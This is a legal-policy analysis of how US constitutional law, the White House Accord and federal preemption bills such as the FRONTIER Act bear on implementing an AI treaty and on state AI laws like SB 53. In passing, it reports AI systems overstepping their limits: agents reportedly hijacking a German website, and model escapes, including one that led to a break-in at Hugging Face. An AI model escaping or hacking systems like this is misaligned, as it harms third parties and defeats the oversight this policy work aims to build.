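The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) says the Court found that Congress had not meant the act to cover a "run of the mill" assault. Prosecutors can still use Section 229 against terrorists and assassins.

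Three justices thought the statute plainly covered what Bond did, so they had to consider the Constitution:

- **Antonin Scalia**, joined by Clarence Thomas, would have limited Congress. He adopted an argument by the law professor Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, who complained that Holmes had never put the two relevant clauses together. As Rosenkranz explained, the combined text empowers Congress to pass laws for carrying out the power "to make Treaties". On this reading Congress can pay negotiators and fund their work, but once a treaty exists it must find some other power to fulfil it. Scalia warned that Congress could otherwise get around a ruling against a federal ban on guns near schools by having the President sign a treaty on the subject with Latvia.
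- **Thomas**, joined by Scalia and in most of his opinion by Samuel Alito, would have limited treaties themselves to dealings between nations and excluded purely domestic matters. He was especially worried about self-executing treaties, which become law without any vote in the House. Blackman (2014), in *Thomas on the Treaty Power in Bond*, quotes that passage at length.
- **Alito** added that a treaty must deal with a matter of legitimate international concern. He thought chemical weapons met that test but an assault like Bond's did not.

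Many lawyers had expected the court to cut *Holland* back in *Bond*, but only three justices would have put enforceable limits on treaties, and only two accepted Scalia's limit on Congress. *Holland* is therefore still the law, as Dodge (2014) concluded in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*. But the six justices in the majority did not defend it, and four of the nine who heard the case, including Scalia, had left the court by the end of 2022. A government lawyer defending an AI statute in 2027 would be unwise to rely on *Holland* alone.

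An AI treaty would probably pass the tests that Thomas and Alito proposed. After OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website, it is hard to argue that preventing such events is a domestic matter. Under Scalia's test, the treaty would be valid, but Congress would need another power to pass the statute carrying it out.

### Whether the commerce power is enough

The Constitution also lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries, and the Supreme Court has held that this power covers economic activities that, taken together, substantially affect that commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the national market.

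Frontier training is a much easier case. A large developer buys chips made abroad, rents or builds data centres in several states, raises money nationally and sells access to customers everywhere. It could argue that a model it keeps for its own staff never enters commerce, but that argument would probably fail under *Raich*, and companies use internal models to build the products they sell.

The Supreme Court has limited the commerce power. It struck down the federal ban on guns near schools in 1995 and part of a law on violence against women in 2000, because neither regulated economic activity. In 2012 a majority also concluded that the power does not let Congress force people to buy health insurance. These limits do not seem to help a company challenge federal rules on AI training, because a large training run is an economic activity that the company has chosen to undertake.

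*Bond* became a dispute about the treaty power partly because the government had stopped defending section 229 under the commerce power earlier in the case. The case also concerned a criminal provision that applied to everyone, not the declarations and inspections that an AI treaty would copy.

So the argument over *Holland* matters less for regulating AI companies than its prominence suggests, but it could still matter if Congress wrote a broad criminal law. Suppose Congress, carrying out a treaty, made it a federal crime to use an AI model to cause harm. The law would cover a teenager who had a chatbot write threatening messages to a neighbour. A court would probably read the crime narrowly, as Roberts did in 2014. If the wording didn't allow that, the justices might have to decide the question about *Holland* that they avoided then. Congress can avoid the difficulty by tying the duties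 to training runs of a stated size and describing any crimes precisely.

If a state university trained a model above the threshold on its own computers, Congress could probably require it to file the same declaration as a company, since the Supreme Court has allowed federal rules that apply to states and private firms alike. But under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress could not use its commerce power to order a state AI office to collect the declarations, and a treaty probably would not change that.

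The Bill of Rights is likely to cause more trouble than federalism, because it applies whichever power Congress uses. Under the Fourth Amendment, government inspectors generally need a warrant to enter business premises without consent. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the court held that an inspector can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that the site was chosen under a reasonable and neutral inspection plan. The chemical scheme's administrative warrants work this way, and five days' notice leaves time to get one. Companies might also claim that compulsory safety statements violate their freedom of speech, or that disclosing trade secrets to foreigners takes their property without compensation. The 1998 act dealt with part of the second complaint by letting companies sue over leaks.

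### When foreign policy displaces state law

Federal action in foreign affairs can also override state laws that obstruct it. Two Supreme Court cases show how far this power extends, and in both the states had admirable aims.

In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the President could tighten or lift as events required. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law, even though Congress had not mentioned state laws. Massachusetts and Congress had the same goal, and a company could obey both laws, but the state's fixed and broader penalties weakened the President's ability to bargain.

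If Congress passed a statute to carry out an AI treaty, a company could cite *Crosby* to argue that a stricter state reporting rule upset a balance that American diplomats had negotiated. The company might win even though the statute and the state rule both aimed at safety. If Congress wanted the state laws to survive, it should say so in the statute.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further because it rested on no statute. California required insurers operating in the state to disclose details of policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. Meanwhile, President Bill Clinton made an executive agreement with Germany to resolve such claims through a voluntary fund. The agreement contained no clause displacing state law. The court nevertheless struck down California's law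 by five votes to four, holding that it conflicted with the federal policy of encouraging voluntary settlement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, objecting that no agreement had addressed disclosure laws like California's.

This case closely resembles a dispute that could arise over AI. A state ordered companies to disclose information, the President preferred a voluntary arrangement, and the President's position prevailed. A future administration could sign an executive agreement that favoured voluntary reporting of AI incidents and then ask a court to set aside SB 53.

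*Medellín* makes that argument much weaker. The justices described the earlier cases as covering "a narrow set of circumstances", the settlement of civil claims between American citizens and foreign governments or nationals, a practice Congress had accepted for 200 years. No such practice exists for AI safety. California also has a far stronger interest in SB 53, which concerns dangers to people in the state, than it had in its insurance law, which concerned events in wartime Europe.

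It is less clear how a court would treat a formal agreement on AI. Quigley notes in *President Bush's Directive on Foreigners Under Arrest* that the Supreme Court, unlike the Texas court before it, did not insist on distinguishing a President's unilateral act from an executive agreement. It is therefore unclear whether Bush would have fared better with a signed agreement with Mexico.

A policy declared without an agreement would have even less force. In February 2026, the United States announced its "rejection of global governance" at an AI summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This is a form of foreign policy, but a court would have difficulty finding that a California rule about reporting accidents conflicts with it.

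For a national authority, the most important limit of *Garamendi* is that it can remove a state duty but cannot create a federal one. After the decision, the insurers had less to disclose, and no federal official gained a right to the information. If a President used the same method against the state AI laws, the country would lose its only compulsory incident reports without gaining federal ones.

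### What a President could do alone

If a President signed the illustrative treaty as a sole executive agreement, the State Department could become the national authority the next day. The President could order federal agencies to declare their training runs and open their data centres to inspectors. Companies could do the same voluntarily, but a company that refused to declare a run would break no American law, and inspectors would have no warrant to enter its site.

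An existing statute can fill some of the gap. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Biden needed no new vote in Congress. But other countries would notice how quickly the duty ended when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

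### The White House Accord

The current administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It is one page of text and a page of signatures. The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

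- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

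The administration has since added dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee meetings by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

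The Accord is not an international agreement, because no other country is a party to it. The Senate did not consent to it as a treaty, and Congress did not pass it as a statute, so a company that dropped its auditor would owe no fine. If the company had advertised its compliance, the Federal Trade Commission might sue it for deceiving customers, but any penalty would be for the false statement, and the suit might not lead to an audit.

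The Accord also does not displace the state laws. *Garamendi* concerned an agreement with a foreign government, while the Accord is an agreement between the President and six domestic companies, so there is no foreign government whose trust a state could damage. In any case, the Accord and SB 53 do not conflict, because a company can both hire an auditor under the Accord and report an incident to California under SB 53.

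The larger weakness for a treaty's purposes is that the auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own directors. The published terms do not require anyone to tell the federal government about an incident, so a national authority could have nothing to send abroad even if six companies were undergoing excellent audits.

Another voluntary arrangement does let the government examine the models more closely. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for federal review of frontier systems, but the administration had not published it by September, when advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it. Federal officials may learn a good deal from the reviews, but other members of a treaty could not rely on the framework, because they cannot read its terms and a company can presumably stop taking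 part.

The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the Accord's steps into laws or regulations. A short statute could do this by requiring the audits, having the results sent to a federal agency and adding a duty to report incidents. Congress could pass it without a treaty, but it would need to state what happens to the laws of California, New York and Illinois, or judges would have to work that out from *Crosby*.

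## Preemption of state AI laws and what each version leaves a treaty authority

Congress has argued for more than a year about whether to override state AI laws. What would replace those laws matters more for a treaty. A federal statute that displaced the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois could give the federal government better information than it has now if the statute also created a federal regulator, but could leave it with almost none if it did not.

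Lawyers call this displacement preemption. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks valid federal law above state law, and it can happen in three ways:

- **Express preemption.** Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services".
- **Field preemption.** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left the states no room. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act this way for the construction and operation of nuclear power plants.
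- **Conflict preemption.** A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, as the Massachusetts sanctions on Burma did in *Crosby*.

The AI bills in Congress use express preemption, but their clauses can work very differently. A clause that sets federal duties is a floor if states may add to those duties and a ceiling if they may not. A moratorium bars state rules for a period without putting a federal rule in their place.

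California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Supremacy Clause would have the same effect, but the words "to the extent" suggest that the legislature expected the rest of the act to stay in force if Congress preempted part of it. This provision applies only to preemption by federal law, so a voluntary promise like the White House Accord does not trigger it.

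### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how supporters of this moratorium then cut it to five years, renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws that apply to everyone and tied it to new federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. In November, Republicans tried to attach a preemption clause to the annual defence bill, but that failed too.

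President Donald Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered inconsistent with federal policy. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Commerce Department was to list such laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to a new AI Litigation Task Force. The order named only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

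The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. A federal agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and Congress gave the commission power over communications. Training a model in a data centre doesn't obviously fall within that power, so the commission may be unable to impose such a standard on developers, even though a treaty seems to need one.

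The President has even less power to preempt state AI laws, because an executive order instructs federal officials and does not repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order on roughly this ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can still pressure states through lawsuits and money.

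### What the Justice Department has challenged

Almost a year later, the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Its cases have concerned other kinds of AI law.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's discrimination law, SB24-205, before it took effect on 30 June. The law imposed duties on developers and users of AI systems that help decide matters such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. The federal government joined the suit later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) described this as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

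The Justice Department alleged that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department pointed to the law's exception for algorithms meant to advance diversity or redress historic discrimination. This argument had little to do with preemption, and it would not work against SB 53, which has no such exception and does not regulate discrimination.

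Colorado's Attorney General agreed not to enforce the state's AI Act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The legislature then replaced the law with a milder one, so the Trump administration won no judgment that it could use elsewhere. In July the administration was still citing the repealed law in a further proposal against state AI rules, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

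In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In November it set up another AI task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main link to the White House on AI (Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). A suit over a frontier law could still come. But the administration has had more than a year since Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, and its choice of targets suggests that it doesn't see the frontier laws as the easiest to beat.

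### The June draft

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to replace burdensome state laws with a national standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the first detailed bipartisan response in early June with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They offered real federal duties in exchange for preemption.

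Most of the duties resembled SB 53's. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that tests AI models. They would have 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI would also license private organisations to audit large developers. To fund this work, the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which then had $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

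In return, the draft would have displaced for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Trahan's office described this as "federalizing" the three frontier laws. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the clause could preempt all three.

The clause reached further than those laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. In the draft, "development" included choosing training objectives and fine-tuning a model. A state law on children's chatbots might therefore be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

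An AI safety group objected that the federal half did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The expiry date matters for a treaty because it would have changed the federal requirements from a ceiling on state regulation to something close to a floor, without a further vote. If the President had signed the draft on 1 February 2027, preemption would have ended on 1 February 2030, and states that hadn't repealed their laws could have started enforcing them again. The summaries describe no such expiry for the federal reporting duty.

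### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

The new version narrows preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States keep their laws on child safety, on how people and businesses use AI, and on what state governments buy. This change moved Public Knowledge, a consumer group, from opposition to support, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

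Within the three subjects, the bill is still a ceiling. Under section 9 of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they predate the federal act. The sponsors clearly meant to cover such laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at. But judges start from the text of a statute, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting "new" or tying it to a date.

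Some of California's powers would probably survive. The bill exempts generally applicable laws, including the statutes underlying Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI. SB 53's whistleblower protection is also outside the three subjects. Of the recommendations that Newsom's administration published in November, the 48-hour reporting rule and compulsory verifiers inside the labs would clearly fall within section 9. A state power to shut down a model might not, though a company would surely argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

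That scheme is stronger than anything the states have. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and deliberate violators could go to prison.

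The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the administration improvised by using export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, as Bullock describes. If an AI treaty required members to halt a dangerous training run, the national authority would have to work through the Secretary of Commerce or ask Congress for another procedure.

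The most important change to incident reporting is in the definitions. The state laws count the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition for both. Stealing a model's weights without hurting anyone would therefore trigger a federal report, and an escape like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face very probably would too. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, mentioned an escape of this kind disclosed that same week and said such incidents shouldn't be kept secret.

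### The Senate and the midterms

In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a separate Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, allow the developer to challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the senators had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Without a text, it is impossible to tell how much state law the bill would override.

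An outline for a SAFE AI Act, dated 19 November, reportedly differs by keeping stronger state laws. A bill that followed it would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Bills that the present Congress hasn't passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. A pure moratorium now looks very unlikely. A ceiling with a federal regulator is still possible, because positions on preemption don't closely follow party lines. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats, and nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the moratorium in 2025. Any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and in the Senate it will normally need 60 votes to end debate.

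### One national market, or no rule at all

Supporters of preemption, including the White House, argue that AI is a national market and that the United States is in a race with China. When the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, a senior department official said that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers to innovation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, adds that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford lawyers in 50 states. In 2025, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy writers who favoured a moratorium, pointed to the roughly 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures.

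The number of bills is a poor measure of what companies have to do. Bullock replied that most such bills never become law, and that the great majority of those that do put no meaningful burden on developers. The start-up argument is also weak against the frontier laws, because most of their duties apply only to large developers.

The different deadlines and audit rules in the three frontier laws cause some trouble, but the laws' definitions are nearly identical, and all three states can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. A patchwork of state laws is a more realistic worry for 2029 than for 2026.

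Opponents of preemption mostly object to removing state rules before a federal rule exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, has made this complaint about successive federal proposals. This objection is compatible with wanting federal law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

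OpenAI has promoted a third route that it calls "reverse federalism". States pass matching laws one after another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. So far, the approach has spread SB 53's definitions fairly well. It is limited as a way to carry out a treaty, because fifty identical state laws would produce fifty sets of reports without giving any federal office a right to receive them.

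Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, makes a better case for federal regulation than the argument about start-ups. Federal agencies have far more staff, money and experience of complicated rulemaking than any state office, and he thinks only the federal government can realistically handle the most serious national security risks. He expects Illinois's audits to weaken over time, partly because the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. A treaty authority would need the same federal capacity.

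### The dormant Commerce Clause

Some opponents argue that state AI laws are already unconstitutional under the dormant Commerce Clause. This is the Supreme Court's long-standing inference, from Congress's power over interstate commerce, that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. In his December order, Trump told the task force to bring cases on this ground.

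A state law that favours local firms over outsiders is almost always invalid. A law that treats them alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, under the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The objection to SB 53 is that it fails this test. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly keep a separate safety framework for each state, so California's rule in effect applies in other states too. Andreessen Horowitz has made a version of this argument, in which states would police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress.

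The main reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in very cramped conditions. Nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states, so farmers in the Midwest had to rebuild their barns or give up a huge market. The producers argued that California was regulating farms outside its borders. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically unconstitutional if it has such effects on businesses in other states, and five voted to let California's law stand.

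SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. Most of the largest frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so outsiders bear less of the cost. The act mainly requires publications and short reports, and its purpose is to protect residents from disasters, which is a traditional job of state government.

*Ross* did not settle the question, though, because the justices disagreed about how to balance burdens against benefits, and most of them thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. If ten states each required a different, incompatible safety test, a developer would have a much stronger case than it has now against three similar laws. New York's act might be easier to challenge than California's, because it requires a company in San Francisco to report to a regulator in another state, but it covers only models with some connection to New York.

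An express preemption clause from Congress would change the position. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), an earlier case about pigs, the court struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. Congress had expressly barred states from adding to federal rules for slaughterhouses, and the sales ban effectively regulated them. The pork law in *Ross* had equally large effects on farms in other states, but no federal statute preempted it. Bullock predicts from *Harris* that states could not avoid an AI preemption clause through clever wording.

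### Matching preemption to federal rules

In 2025, Bullock proposed that the scope of preemption in any bill should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress passed transparency rules for frontier developers and protections for their whistleblowers, it could displace the matching parts of SB 53 and leave the rest. A broader federal system could justify broader preemption. He does not rule out preemption that simply deregulates, as the airline act did, but he wants it limited to narrow, well-understood subjects that Congress has deliberately decided no government should regulate.

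He cites the history of electricity, aviation and nuclear power. States and the federal government took decades to divide authority over each, as the technology developed, and nobody could have drawn the line sensibly at the start. He therefore favours short periods of preemption and suggests that even three years may be too long for AI.

The moratorium clearly fails the test, and the June draft partly fails it. The FRONTIER Act nearly meets it, but the Act's text has at least two gaps that would matter for a treaty.

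The first concerns smaller models. Section 9 would stop states from requiring reports of incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If a model just below the 10^26 threshold caused a disaster, no government could require its developer to report it under an AI-specific rule. The gap could widen as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the new federal regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. If the members of an AI treaty agreed on a lower threshold, the United States would need another act of Congress to adopt it.

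The other gap concerns training runs. The bill would stop states from making developers disclose information about a model's training where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, so a state could no longer require declarations of large training runs for safety reasons. The bill's federal registry would not supply those declarations because it lists developers, not training runs.

The bill could also leave a temporary gap. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the main regulations, but section 9 does not delay the ban on state rules. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the regulations would be due on 28 August. The statutory duty to report incidents might apply in the meantime, but the official receiving the reports would first need an appointment, staff and a secure way to receive them. Congress could prevent the gap by letting state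 reporting rules continue until the federal office was ready.

### Four outcomes against the illustrative treaty

The table tests four possible outcomes against the illustrative treaty's three duties. The two rows with a federal regulator assume duties like those in the FRONTIER Act.

| Outcome | Declaring training runs | Reporting incidents within 72 hours | Admitting inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
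| No federal law | No legal basis | Partial: companies must report to states, and only New York and Illinois set 72 hours | No legal basis |
| Moratorium | No legal basis, and states cannot create one | No legal basis; voluntary reports only | No legal basis |
| Ceiling with a federal regulator | Partial: large developers register, but do not declare each run | Yes, if the federal deadline is short enough | Partial: licensed private verifiers get access, foreign inspectors do not |
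| Floor with a federal regulator | As under the ceiling, and a state could require declarations itself | As under the ceiling, with state reports as a backup | As under the ceiling, and a state could add its own right of entry |

None of the four outcomes would satisfy the whole treaty. Even if Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act in full, it would have to pass further legislation, because no bill so far gives a foreign inspection team the right to enter a data centre.

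A moratorium would leave a treaty authority worst off because state laws are the country's only source of compulsory incident reports. If one took effect in 2027 and the United States then joined the treaty, the country could still name a national authority. But New York's regulator could no longer demand a report within 72 hours, and no federal official would have gained the power to do so. State attorneys general could still investigate under general laws, but only after learning of an incident some other way.

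A moratorium might also make a later federal law less likely. Bullock argues that states' laws give Congress a reason to bargain, because companies and their allies will accept some federal duties in exchange for preemption. Once they have preemption without those duties, they have little reason to accept any.

A good ceiling would be better for a treaty authority than today's arrangement, though this comparison is less obvious and many supporters of state laws treat any ceiling as a loss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would hear of stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt, and it could tell the treaty organisation without waiting for a state office to decide whether to share the news. The federal deadline would still need to be shortened, because the June draft copied California's 15 days and the treaty has a 72-hour rule.

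A floor imposes the same federal duties as a ceiling but keeps state regulators as a backup. If the Commerce Department neglected the work, or a later administration cut its staff, the state offices would still be collecting reports. States could also act sooner when a new kind of danger appeared. But developers would face more paperwork, and a state might pass a rule that interfered with the treaty, such as a ban on showing safety records to foreign officials. Congress could address such conflicts with a floor that lets states demand more of companies but forbids them to obstruct inspections or the sharing of reports with the national authority.

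## State agencies as helpers of a national authority

If the state AI laws survive, a national authority will want help from the offices that run them. Cal OES receives incident reports, New York's office will have fee income to hire specialists, and both may come to know the companies better than most federal officials do. The federal government can ask these offices for help, pay them for it or work without them. Under the Constitution, it cannot order them to help and may not even be able to demand copies of their reports.

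### The anti-commandeering cases

The rule that protects state offices grew out of a dispute over nuclear waste. In 1985 Congress tried to make each state deal with its own low-level radioactive waste. States with disposal sites could charge more for waste from states that missed the law's deadlines, and could eventually turn it away. In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Supreme Court upheld those measures but struck down a harsher one, under which a state that had made no arrangements by 1996 had to either regulate as Congress wanted or take ownership of the waste and the liabilities that came with it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned in part that if Congress could make a state legislature pass an unpopular law, voters would punish state politicians for Congress's decision.

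Five years later the court extended the rule from legislatures to officials. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check handgun buyers' backgrounds until a federal computer system was ready, and sheriffs from Montana and Arizona sued. According to the case summary in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the government replied that the checks were a "discrete, ministerial" task that involved no policymaking. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the federal government may not compel states "to enact or administer a federal regulatory program".

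Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the country might one day need state officers quickly, for example to respond to an epidemic or international terrorism. A fast-moving AI incident would be a similar emergency. But the majority refused to weigh the burden on the states against the benefit to the country, so an order to state officers would be unconstitutional even if there were a good reason for it.

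In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), seven justices saw no meaningful difference between forbidding a state to act and ordering it to act. Defenders of a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting had relied on that distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*, Congress can displace state law only when it regulates private actors, not by issuing commands to state governments.

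*Murphy* affects how Congress could write a federal floor that keeps states from obstructing a treaty. If a state banned companies from showing safety records to foreign inspectors, Congress could require the companies to show them, and that requirement would override the state ban. A clause barring state offices from withholding incident reports from the national authority is much riskier, because it regulates only states.

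Applied to the illustrative treaty, the cases come out roughly like this:

| What Congress might do | Would it be constitutional? |
| --- | --- |
| Order Cal OES to collect incident reports for the treaty | No |
| Order state police to escort inspectors | No |
| Require companies to report to a federal agency and admit inspectors | Yes, with warrants where companies refuse entry |
| Override a state law that stops companies from co-operating | Yes |
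| Pay a state office to help | Yes, within limits |
| Accept help that a state offers | Yes |
| Order a state office to hand over reports it already has | Unsettled |

### Paying for help and asking for it

Congress often uses funding to get states to do what it could not order them to do. To establish a national drinking age of 21, it withheld part of the federal transport money from states that set a lower one, and the Supreme Court allowed this in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States* contrasts that approach with the Brady Act, which commanded local officers to run background checks on handgun buyers.

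The conditions have to be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and the threatened loss can't be so large that a state has no real choice. In 2012 the court ruled that Congress had broken this last rule by threatening all of a state's existing Medicaid funding. So Congress could offer Cal OES a grant for a secure link to Washington and a weekend duty officer, on condition that it forward every report within 12 hours. If Congress threatened California's disaster relief instead, the state could sue and might well win.

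It would be easier for the federal government to ask states for help. The majority in *Printz* pointed out that when President Woodrow Wilson needed state officers to help run the draft in 1917, he asked the governors. SB 53 already permits Cal OES to send incident reports to the federal government, so the two could set a deadline by memorandum, without a new statute. I expect California would agree under most governors. But a later governor could withdraw, and the other countries in the treaty would still hold the United States to its 72-hour deadline.

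### Reports already in a state's files

The Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether Congress could require Cal OES to hand over a report of a serious incident if the office declined to share it. The *Printz* majority did not rule on federal laws that only require states to provide information. In a separate opinion, O'Connor gave an example of such a law, which requires police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

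Such a law would arguably be valid, since forwarding a document takes a few minutes and does not require the state to make policy. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the court also unanimously upheld a federal law that restricts how states disclose drivers' personal details. It treated the states as owners of databases, subject to rules that also bind private firms that resell the data.

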